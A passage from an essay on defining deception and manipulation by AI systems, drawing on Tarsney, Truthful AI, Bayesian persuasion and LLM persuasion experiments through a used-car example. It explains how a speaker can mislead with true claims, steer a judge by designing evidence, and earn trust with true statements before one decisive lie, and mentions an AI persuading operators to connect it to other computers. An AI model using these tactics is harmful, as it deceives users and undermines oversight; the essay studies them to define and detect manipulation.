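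One fix is to consult versions of the person whom the influence didn't reach. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes such a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, but warns that he may have misunderstood it. The AI imagines the person's future self after each action it could take. It takes an action only if these future selves approve of it on the whole, including those for whom the AI did something else. Suppose a brilliant advertisement would make Nora want a world full of paper clips. In the future where she sees it, she is delighted. In nearly all the others, an honest AI tells her what the advertisement would lead to, and she hates the idea. So the AI doesn't show it to her.

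This shares a useful feature with noninterference, which also compares what happens under different inputs. Still, someone has to decide how much each future counts, and the person's own approval doesn't settle that. The commenter imagines one powerful experience that would make a person care more about cats than dogs, by 1 unit, with no experience that pushes the other way. If futures with and without this experience get equal weight, the person's values in effect move by half a unit. Perhaps the experience should count for less if it is strange and hard to arrange, and for more if shielding her from it would take elaborate measures.

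### Two meanings of "endorse"

Philosophers also use "endorse" in this context, but in a different sense from the one in security. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want. Two addicts may crave the same drug, but one hates the craving and wishes he would act on a different desire, while the other is content with it. In the usual philosophical shorthand, the contented addict endorses his craving.

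When a programmer endorses a web page, she permits it to affect the dose. She made that decision when she wrote the program, and neither the page nor the dose influenced it. In Frankfurt's account, by contrast, a craving and the person's attitude to it are in the same mind, so someone who can change one may be able to change the other. Frankfurt also thought that a person's responsibility for acting on these attitudes didn't depend on how she acquired them. A hypnotist could therefore make Nora both want the car and wholeheartedly approve of wanting it, and her desire would still pass Frankfurt's test.

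John Christman added a condition about how a desire is acquired in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way she acquired it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. The lack of resistance must not come from anything that impairs self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose Nora likes a make of car because of years of adverts with sea views. The desire is her own if she wouldn't have resisted the adverts' influence had she noticed it, but not if she would have.

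We can apply Frankfurt's test to Nora as she is today, just as we can inspect a dose without knowing who set it. Christman's test is closer to information-flow security, since it depends on how she came to have the attitude and on what would have happened if she had been paying attention. It also relies heavily on its clauses about self-reflection, because without them a hypnotist could satisfy the test by removing Nora's tendency to resist. But those clauses make the test depend on what she would think in a better state of mind, so her actual approval is no longer decisive.

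### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Christian Tarsney's account specifies that better state in a way that researchers could, at least in principle, set up. An agent is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or a choice if two things hold:

1. Somebody has presented her with all available information relevant to it, where "available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet.
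2. She has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the question or choice is.

He then defines deception and manipulation. A statement deceives its addressee about a question if it tends to move her beliefs on that question further from the ones she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It manipulates her in a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. A "statement" can be any stretch of language, from a sentence to an essay.

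Suppose Nora has seen the worn tyres and gives a crash a probability of 0.3. If she read the accident records, the service history and the old sale adverts, and had a free weekend to think about them, she would endorse 0.5. Her current belief is 0.2 away from the one she would endorse.

| A message moves her to | Distance from 0.5 afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Not deceptive |
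| 0.2 | 0.3 | Deceptive |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Deceptive |

The message that takes her to 0.6 overshoots, but it leaves her closer than before. The one that takes her to 0.9 pushes her in the right direction and much too far. Writing $p$ for her belief before the message, $p'$ for her belief after it, and $q$ for the belief she would endorse, the message is deceptive if

$$|p' - q| > |p - q|$$

Tarsney also suggests using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises misplaced certainty heavily. The choice of measure can change whether a message counts as deceptive. Suppose Nora would endorse a probability of 0.1, and a message moves her from 0.2 to 0.01. By simple subtraction, her distance from 0.1 falls slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. By the divergence, measured from the belief she would endorse, it rises from about 0.04 to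 about 0.14, so the message is deceptive.

For choices, Tarsney uses a ranking instead of a distance. A message that leads Nora to buy the new car, when she would otherwise have kept her old one, is manipulative if she would rank buying below keeping from the semi-ideal vantage point. The informed Nora judges what would be best for the actual Nora, which isn't always what the informed Nora would do herself. She wouldn't pay a mechanic to inspect the car, because she has already seen the records, but she may well want the actual Nora to pay for an inspection.

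The definition handles several awkward cases well. The seller who mentions cheap insurance and leaves out expensive repairs deceives Nora about the cost of the car if she ends up further from what she would conclude if she knew the repair figures. The navigation app does nothing wrong when it sends her the best way home, even if she follows it without thinking. Tarsney makes this point against rules about bypassing deliberation, since a speaker may be so trustworthy that people simply take its advice. However, he notes that he relies on such apps so blindly that one could easily steer him past particular billboards. Jacques might well have endorsed his new belief about God and still regarded suicide as the worse choice, in which case James's arguments would be manipulative but not deceptive.

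Some other results of the definition seem odd. Say the assistant knows that the paint is original and that the frame is bent. The fact about the paint alone would lower Nora's estimate to 0.2, but both facts together would bring it to 0.5. If the assistant reports both in one message, the definition doesn't count the message as deceptive. If it sends them separately, the true remark about the paint counts as deceptive until the second message arrives. The definition also implies that a friend who moves Nora from 0.3 to 0.5 by inventing a witness to the crash has not deceived her about the crash. He has deceived her about whether there was a witness, so the definition does count the lie as deceptive if we apply it to that question.

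### Paternalism, intent and cost

Tarsney deliberately uses the word "endorse" to make his standard depend on Nora's own judgement. He could instead have called a statement deceptive when it leads people away from the truth, or from what the evidence supports. But a speaker could then meet the standard while misleading people for their own good, for example by hiding evidence of vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or by exaggerating how quickly exercise improves health. Somebody would have to make controversial judgements about which beliefs are justified and what is good for people to tell helpful misdirection from harmful misdirection. Where those judgements aren't controversial, he thinks, paternalism is generally unnecessary. Allowing misdirection that seems helpful would amount to training AI systems to spread the beliefs and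 values of their developers or regulators.

For the same reason, Tarsney doesn't idealise the listener very much. She sees only public information and has limited time, and he doesn't assume that she reasons well or reaches the right conclusion. Her mistakes can therefore become the standard. If someone has read everything about vaccines, thought about it for months and still believes that they are poison, then a message that moves her towards the medical consensus counts as deceptive. Tarsney accepts this mostly because of who would hold the power otherwise, and his reasons are stronger for political questions than for the boiling point of water.

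Tarsney also leaves out intent, which traditional accounts of deception require. His main reason is practical, since a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, and even if they agreed, a particular system's intentions would be hard to work out. Human intentions don't always help either, since a language model can invent a slander about a real person without any human meaning to deceive, and a campaign's AI-written text messages may mislead voters without the staff knowing.

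To measure all this directly, evaluators would need to know what people believe about each question before talking to the AI, what they believe afterwards, and what they endorse once they have seen the evidence and had time to think. Tarsney estimates that doing this for many people and many questions would take at least thousands of working hours for a single model. Companies also make cheap modified versions of models, and each would need its own test. He calls this "not remotely realistic to do at scale" and proposes handing much of the work to other AI systems.

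It is also hard to say what the evidence is. All the relevant public information about a used car might fill a folder, but on immigration policy it would fill a library. Somebody would have to choose which parts to show, in what order and in whose summary, and that person would also be a speaker.

### Byrnes's doubt that any definition exists

Byrnes suspects that nobody will find an exact definition of manipulation. Drawing on his argument about free will, he says that people talk about manipulation as if a person's wants had no earlier causes. The better an observer can predict Nora, the less sense it makes to say that a decision began with her. A very capable AI could foresee her response to each thing it might say, so her choice would look to it like a consequence of what it chose to say.

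Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they dislike it. They also count the motives they are happy with as their own and treat unwelcome ones as intrusions. If he is right, a rule based on approval describes how people use the word "manipulation", but it doesn't give them an independent way to check whether they have used it correctly.

After going through the proposals in the alignment literature, Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", meaning a precise definition that would still hold when a capable AI looked for loopholes in it. He takes seriously one idea close to Tarsney's, which is to compare an influence with what the person would work out on her own, given infinite time and good circumstances. He worries that this reflection may have no definite result, that someone with infinite time might go mad, and that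 many people might not reach true beliefs. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions don't require infinite time, and Tarsney accepts that people may reach false beliefs. Byrnes sets the idea aside mainly because he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal, which is an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the definition.

In the most ambitious reply, a commenter tries to show that an exact notion must exist. A general intelligence solves large problems by splitting them into subgoals and assigning these to different parts of itself. A part working on one subgoal could often do better by taking over the parts working on others. A mind whose parts did this all the time could never finish a complicated plan, so any working mind must have some way for its parts to influence one another without overwriting one another's goals. The commenter guesses that capable minds would tend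 to arrive at the same method, but admits that the argument doesn't show what it is.

Another commenter gave the human example of someone who needs to buy food. She may tie a string round her finger as a reminder, but she doesn't consider making herself vomit so that she will be hungrier and buy more. Both would influence her later self in the direction she wants, yet she rules out the second without needing a theory. Byrnes answered that the brain doesn't have such separate parts, and that a person planning dinner is more like someone examining one corner of a painting with the rest still in the back of her mind. Her other wishes can therefore keep her from choosing the bad plan. Either way, the comparison is limited, because the parts of one mind serve the same person, whereas Nora and the seller want different things.

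One commenter made a simpler and stronger reply to Byrnes's argument, which is that wishes and beliefs still make sense in a world where everything has causes, and that one can define manipulation there as getting someone to act against her own wishes and in favour of yours. Tarsney's definition doesn't need an uncaused self either. It only compares Nora's 0.6 after the message with the 0.5 she would reach after a weekend with the records, and both numbers have causes. Byrnes told a commenter that he discussed free will to make readers open to the possibility that no definition exists, and that the essay rests mainly on its survey of proposals. The survey gives some reason for pessimism, but people can fail to define an idea many times before somebody succeeds.

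His worry about whether reflection has a definite result does apply to Tarsney's account, even with finite time. Suppose Nora would settle on 0.5 if she read the accident records first, and on 0.7 if she read the old adverts first. A message that moves her from 0.3 to 0.75 is deceptive if we use the first order, since her distance from 0.5 grows from 0.2 to 0.25. It is harmless if we use the second, since her distance from 0.7 shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05. Tarsney's two conditions don't determine which order to use.

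## Accepting influence because what is said is true

Whether the car has been in a crash doesn't depend on the order in which Nora reads about it, so another endorsement rule tests the message instead of the listener. It counts a message's influence on her beliefs as endorsed if the message is true, or at least well supported. This works like a validity check on data. The dose program accepted any rate between 2 and 5, no matter who wrote the web page or what they wanted, and this rule likewise accepts any statement that fits the facts.

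The rule lets a stranger warn Nora about her brakes and stops a seller from inventing a clean service record. But applying it requires somebody to know what is true, which is much harder than checking whether a number lies between 2 and 5.

### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) set out a detailed standard of this kind for AI systems. They distinguish honesty, which is asserting only what one believes, from truthfulness, which is asserting only what is true. They prefer to enforce truthfulness, partly because it is unclear what an AI system believes, and partly because enforcing honesty can encourage false beliefs. If training rewards a system for telling customers that a car is sound, and punishes it only for contradicting its own beliefs, it may come to believe the claim whether or not it is true. A developer could also plant the belief on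 purpose.

They also considered banning only harmful falsehoods. A judge would then have to trace what happened to each listener afterwards, and would miss people who never found out they had been deceived.

Nobody can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose banning "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Suppose Nora's assistant says that the car has never crashed. The assistant was negligent if it had the accident report, whatever its reason for making the statement, but not if it relied on a record that no current system could have recognised as forged.

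When evaluators can't settle a question, such as how minimum wage laws affect employment, they would penalise a system for giving either answer confidently but not for giving a hedged one. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues admit that hedges may not protect people from a very skilled deceiver. They also worry that political interests could gain control over what counts as false and use it for censorship or propaganda.

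The standard is deliberately narrow. It doesn't depend on how listeners react, and it almost always lets a system stay silent. Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they think this requirement is too vague to enforce at first. So the seller who tells Nora about the cheap insurance and leaves out the expensive repairs meets the standard. In an example from Tarsney, a politician who knows his plan will raise taxes for everybody would also meet it by announcing that some people may have to pay higher taxes. So would a news channel that reported one group's real crimes day after day until viewers believed that the group was unusually criminal.

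### Asking the speaker

Evans and colleagues try to close this gap with follow-up questions, which they call "truthfulness amplification". Nora could ask the assistant whether she would change her mind if she researched the car herself for a day, or whether a particular firm of independent auditors would call the last three minutes of conversation misleading. If the firm has published enough verdicts on similar conversations, the second question has a clear answer, and a wrong answer would be a negligent falsehood. A ban on plain falsehoods could therefore also catch subtler misdirection. If the assistant refuses to answer, Nora should stop trusting it.

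It's a clever idea, and Tarsney agrees that it is useful but doesn't think it is enough. People who read an advert or a campaign leaflet usually can't ask it anything. A capable system might win so much trust that its users don't think to ask, or it might find answers that mislead without being flatly false, and some users will ask the wrong question. Evans and colleagues themselves say that a system restricted to checkable facts could still cherry-pick them, and that questions would only reduce the bias. Nobody can yet directly check the answers to some questions, such as whether the assistant chose a statement in order to convince her.

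All these difficulties arise because the listener lacks either a fact or a chance to ask. An example from economics avoids them, because the listener knows the speaker's aim and method and the speaker hides nothing.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Before seeing any evidence, she and the prosecutor both believe this probability is 0.3.

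The prosecutor decides how to investigate: whom to call, which forensic tests to run, what to ask the experts. The law makes him report the full outcome, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. The one that suits him best reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. When the report is "guilty", Bayes' rule gives the judge

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{report "guilty"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

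which is just enough to convict. (The model assumes that she convicts when she is exactly undecided. If she didn't, the prosecutor would only need a very slightly better test.) Here is what happens to 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty:

| Investigation | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |
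| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

If the investigation wrongly pointed to more than 3/7 of the innocent, a "guilty" report would leave the judge's probability of guilt below 0.5, and she would acquit. If it pointed to fewer, the prosecutor would lose convictions. He also doesn't want it to clear any of the guilty, since he would lose those convictions and his "guilty" reports would be less convincing.

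The same strategy works with other numbers. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's probabilities after the report average out to the one she started with, and here they do: $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The prosecutor can spread them around that average however he likes. If the probability of guilt starts at $p$ and she convicts at a higher probability $t$, he can get a conviction rate of $p/t$. With $t = 0.5$, he could convict 20% of defendants even if only 10% were guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would get him more convictions, even one that let him lie. They also show that a speaker can nearly always gain like this when the listener has a limited set of options and there is some news that he would want her to hear.

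The judge reasons faultlessly, and the prosecutor influences her only through her reasoning, so the influence counts as endorsed under the rule about reasoning. She meets the requirement of awareness because she knows what he wants and how he designed the investigation. Van Fraassen's reflection principle also holds, because she should expect her credence after the investigation to be 0.3 on average. Even Tarsney's definition does not rule out the influence if nobody ever ran the decisive test. Its result is then not available to anyone, and her credence would still be 0.5 if she had all the available evidence.

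The prosecutor also tells the judge nothing false, even when he gives a "guilty" report about an innocent person, because the report needn't contain that word. He could truthfully say that the defendant owns a coat like the one in the video, and leave the judge to work out that all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones own such a coat.

One can see the steering only by comparing what different speakers would have done. If the defence lawyer chose the investigation, he would choose none, because the judge acquits by default, and the conviction rate would be 0%. With an investigator who only wanted the truth it would be 30%, and with the prosecutor it is 60%. The defendants are the same in all three cases, and every report is accurate. A guilty defendant's file might also look much the same whether the prosecutor or the neutral investigator compiled it.

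A fact-checker can establish whether a single message is true by comparing it with the world. Steering depends on how the speaker selects messages, so detecting it requires comparing alternatives, just as checking noninterference requires comparing runs of a program. A fact-checker who checked each of the prosecutor's reports separately would find them all true.

On average, and by her own measure, the judge is no worse off than she was without the report, so one could say that this isn't manipulation. But her measure might not capture the harm to the 30 innocent people in prison. She would also have been right every time if someone with her interests had designed the investigation, so her loss is the difference between the prosecutor's choice and a better one.

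The same thing happens outside courts. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies that commission independent studies on smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol any patients, which makes it hard to change the design or bury the result later. But a company that registers a trial still chooses the question, the rival drug and the patients.

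### What a sceptical listener can work out

But a listener who knows that a speaker is choosing his facts can ask what he has left out. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this for speakers who can't lie but can leave things out, and the result is surprisingly strong.

Suppose an inspector grades used cars from 1 to 5, and all five grades are equally common. Every seller has a certificate of his car's grade, which he may show or hide. Nora will pay £1,000 times the grade she expects a car to have.

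1. If every seller hid his certificate, she would expect an average car and pay £3,000. The sellers of grades 4 and 5 would do better by showing theirs.
2. The hidden certificates would then average 2, and Nora would pay £2,000 for such a car, so the sellers of grade 3 would show theirs too.
3. The remaining ones would average 1.5, so the sellers of grade 2 would follow.

Only sellers of grade 1 cars have nothing to gain from showing the certificate, so Nora can assume that any car with a hidden certificate is a grade 1. She learns the grade of every car even though no law requires disclosure. If this always worked, a ban on falsehoods would be nearly all the protection she needed.

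It relies on several assumptions, though, including that Nora knows the seller has a certificate. Suppose 50 out of 100 cars never went to the inspector, and their average quality is 3. The sellers of the 10 grade 1 cars and the 10 grade 2 cars can then withhold their certificates, and Nora can't tell their cars from the uninspected ones. The 70 cars sold without a certificate have an average quality of $(150 + 10 + 20)/70 \approx 2.57$. Sellers of grade 3 cars still show their certificates, but the owner of a grade 1 car gets about £2,570 for it by not showing one.

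She also has to know which way the speaker is biased. If a dealer pays her assistant, she should suspect that it has left out faults, and if a rival dealer pays it, she should suspect that it has left out merits. If she can't tell which, she can infer little from its omissions. She then has to make the inference, because a buyer who reads nothing into a missing certificate pays £3,000 for a grade 1 car.

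With political questions, Nora can't even list what a speaker could have mentioned. A car has one certificate, but there are thousands of true and relevant facts about immigration. Even the most scrupulous speaker leaves out nearly all of them, so an omission gives her hardly any evidence of bad faith.

More scepticism wouldn't help the judge, who is already as suspicious as she ought to be. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version in which the prosecutor may hide his results, provided that the judge can verify whatever he tells her, and the outcomes are the same. The prosecutor doesn't need to hide anything, because he didn't run the test that would have cleared the 30 innocent people.

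### Counting what a speaker adds and withholds

Two measures from computer security fit this distinction. *Quantification of Integrity*, by Clarkson and Schneider, defines contamination as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, and suppression as the amount of information missing from outputs. Contamination mirrors the leaking of secrets. According to the 2014 journal version, suppression has no interesting counterpart for secrecy.

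Adding a flattering remark to a complete service record contaminates the record without suppressing anything. A printer that smudges half the page suppresses information, but there is no contamination because nobody chose the smudge. The two researchers use the term program suppression for the loss of information about a program's *correct* output, whether an attacker or a programming mistake causes it.

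Both are measured in bits, with contamination based on conditional mutual information and suppression on entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). Roughly,

$$\text{contamination} = I(U; O \mid T), \qquad \text{program suppression} = H(O_{\text{correct}} \mid O)$$

where $U$ is the untrusted input, $T$ the trusted input, $O$ the output that the program gives and $O_{\text{correct}}$ the one it should have given.

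In the courtroom, the output is the judge's verdict and the trusted input is the truth about the defendant. The correct verdict initially has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, so all 0.88 bits are missing from the verdict. With the prosecutor's investigation, 0.60 bits are missing, because the judge remains exactly undecided in 60% of cases. To measure contamination, we can let a coin toss decide whether the prosecutor or the defence lawyer runs the investigation. Someone who knew whether the defendant was guilty would then learn 0.48 bits, out of a possible 1, about who had won the toss from the verdict.

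So measuring contamination reveals the steering, which fact-checking the reports could not. But suppression is, oddly, lower for the prosecutor than for someone who investigates nothing, although his investigation leads to 30 wrongful convictions and investigating nothing leads to none. His investigation gives the judge 0.28 bits of real information without improving her verdicts at all. Those bits still lower his suppression, because it depends on how much she learns, regardless of whether it is useful to her.

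*Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, 2015) extends an existing tool to compute both measures for programs in a small language, treating each program as a system that moves between states with known probabilities. This method can't be applied directly to a person like Nora, but researchers can estimate contamination for people more crudely by assigning a speaker's goal at random and measuring how much the listeners' opinions follow it.

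### Persuading people with many facts

In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a given position on an issue from a politically balanced set of 707. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

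Each model also got one of eight instructions about how to persuade, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

The researchers then counted 466,769 checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and rated their accuracy with the help of a language model that could search the web. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions tested.

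Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a second model to pick, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one likely to shift opinion most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

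A model forced to replace its false claims with true ones would probably persuade about as well, so the truth rule may do little to limit the most persuasive speakers. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than before, though this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

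Personal information made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave models participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some cases their age, gender and politics. They also trained models on such data. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1. So the models persuaded people mainly with material they could have given to anyone.

### Competing with experts

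*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions. Shifts in opinion are measured relative to a chat with an AI about something non-political.

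| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Further shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average.

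The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limit also cut the number of words, so this test alone can't isolate the effect of the claims. But when the researchers included both claims and words in one statistical model, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion.

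As in 2025, the number of claims predicted persuasion across the groups better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and listeners felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. For a truth rule to have any effect in such conversations, claims have to be checked before they reach the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and run the systems.

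In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either the AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants re-rated their opinions on the policy questions. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested repeated conversations, and people who use a chatbot every day have many of them.

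### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can also move people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still about that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. This is nearly ideal influence by the truth rule, and few people would call it manipulation, although the model was instructed to change people's minds.

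*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports the reverse experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and told it to argue either for or against the theory. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, with or without its usual safeguards. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

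This is probably the best evidence for the truth rule, and it also suggests where the rule stops working. A speaker who argues for a false conspiracy theory using only accurate claims soon runs out of good ones. But both sides of a debate over raising a tax or building a railway have more true facts than they could fit into a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers assigned each model a side, and people's opinions moved toward that side.

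## When the speaker can influence the judgement that accepts

In most conversations, the listener applies the endorsement rule. Nora decides whether a claim is well supported, whether an argument convinces her, and whether she approves of being persuaded. She bases these judgements on her current beliefs, some of which the speaker may have given her ten minutes earlier.

Computer security rules this out by requiring robustness: the attacker can't influence whether or how the program makes an exception. We can write the same requirement for Nora. Let $S(m_1, \dots, m_k)$ be her state of mind after the speaker's first $k$ messages, and let $a(S, m)$ be 1 if she accepts the message $m$ in that state and 0 if she doesn't. Her acceptance is robust if, for every $m$ and any two histories,

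$$a\big(S(m_1,\dots,m_k),\, m\big) = a\big(S(m'_1,\dots,m'_k),\, m\big)$$

So the listener's decision to accept a message may depend on the message and on what she knows from other sources, but not on what the same speaker told her before. Hardly anyone meets this condition, because people believe a colleague more after he has been right a few times.

### Three true statements and a false one

Suppose Nora accepts a claim without checking it if she trusts its source at 0.8 or more. She estimates trust by Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the chance that a run of successes will continue. If she has checked $n$ statements from a source and all were true, her trust is

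$$\frac{1+n}{2+n}$$

A car dealer's assistant, which she has never dealt with, now makes four statements.

| Statement | Does Nora check it? | Is it true? | Her trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| The car has had two owners | Yes | Yes | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| The battery is new | Yes | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| The warranty runs until June | Yes | Yes | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| The car has never crashed | No | No | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

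Nora obeyed her rule at every step and still accepted a lie. (The last figure assumes that she counts the lie as another true statement, which raises her trust in the assistant.) If the first statement had been false, her trust after three statements would have been 3/5, and she would have checked the claim about the crash. So the assistant's earlier messages determined whether she accepted that claim without checking it.

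The formal theory would probably allow this. Cecchetti and colleagues let data that a program has already endorsed influence later endorsements, because otherwise a program could never act on anything it had accepted. Nora's trust depends only on statements she checked. But by checking the battery, she learns only that it is new, not why the assistant chose to mention it. Laplace's rule treats each statement as a draw from a source with some fixed chance of being right, and a speaker who chooses when to lie has no such fixed chance.

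A higher threshold only increases the number of true statements the speaker needs to make. A threshold of 0.95 takes 18 and one of 0.99 takes 98, which a language model can produce very easily. If Nora discovers the lie, her trust falls to 4/6, and four more true statements bring it back to 0.8.

Nora could allow for liars who wait before lying. Suppose she starts by thinking it 45% likely that the assistant always tells the truth, 45% likely that it is careless and right half the time, and 10% likely that it tells the truth until a lie would benefit it. Three true statements count heavily against carelessness, but a patient liar would have made them too, so her probability that she is dealing with one rises from 10% to about 16%. However many true statements follow, her trust in the claim that matters can't go above 82%, whereas Laplace's rule would take it as close to 100% as the speaker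 liked. Allowing for patient liars is better, but Nora needs some basis for the 10%.

An honest friend earns trust in the same way, and the friend's first three messages could be identical to the assistant's. If a speaker's record couldn't affect whether Nora believed him, she could never learn whom to believe. Full robustness is therefore too strict for listeners, much as noninterference was, so in practice we have to decide which part of the judgement the speaker shouldn't be able to influence.

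### Judging by the standards she held before

One could judge every message by the standards Nora had before the conversation began. Her trust in the assistant would then stay at 0.5, and she would check the claim about the crash.

The drawback is that she can't learn better standards. Say she has always believed that a full service book proves a car was looked after. The assistant points out that anyone can buy a rubber stamp, and suggests that she ring the garages named in the book. That is good advice about how to judge evidence, but by her old standards the book is enough proof, so her new caution doesn't count as endorsed.

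A compromise would be to accept new standards if the old ones allow each step of the change. But the four statements about the car also pass that test, because Nora's original rule allowed each increase in trust.

It is also unclear when a conversation begins. If someone talks to the same chatbot every day, earlier sessions may have shaped the standards she brings to each new one. Using the standards she held when she first used the chatbot would solve this, but it could mean judging her at forty by what she thought at thirty.

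### Judging by an outside party

Nora could instead leave the decision to a mechanic who has never spoken to the dealer. Nothing the assistant told her can influence his opinion of the car. But the dealer may send him customers, or learn which faults he tends to overlook. The mechanic then needs as much protection from the dealer as Nora did, and so does whoever inspects the mechanic.

The regress can stop at someone the speaker can't influence. An inspector who is drawn by lot and sees only the car is fairly safe from that influence. Such a person is much harder to find for a question about immigration, because anyone competent to judge it has spent years hearing the same campaigners as everybody else. On such a question, Nora would also be giving up her own judgement for that of someone whose values she may not share, which is the paternalism Tarsney wanted to avoid.

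### Waiting and checking

Nora can follow a rule of waiting a week before acting on advice without help from anyone else. Waiting gives her time to read other things, and the effects of a single AI conversation on political opinions mostly faded within months. But the fading didn't depend on whether the claims were true, so delay weakens good advice too. Waiting also doesn't protect her from a speaker who writes to her every day that week, and it is the wrong rule in an emergency, such as when her brakes are smoking.

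Checking addresses the problem in the example more directly, since the lie succeeded only because Nora had stopped checking. If she checks everything, she hardly needs the assistant. If she checks one claim in five, chosen at random and regardless of trust, ten lies have an 11% chance of all going undetected, but a single lie has an 80% chance. Random checks expose habitual liars but do much less against a speaker who needs to lie once. Tarsney warns that a hostile AI system might need only one or two successful deceptions to gain a decisive advantage. Nora could instead check the claims with the highest stakes, as long as she doesn't rely on the speaker to identify them.

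### Letting an opponent reply

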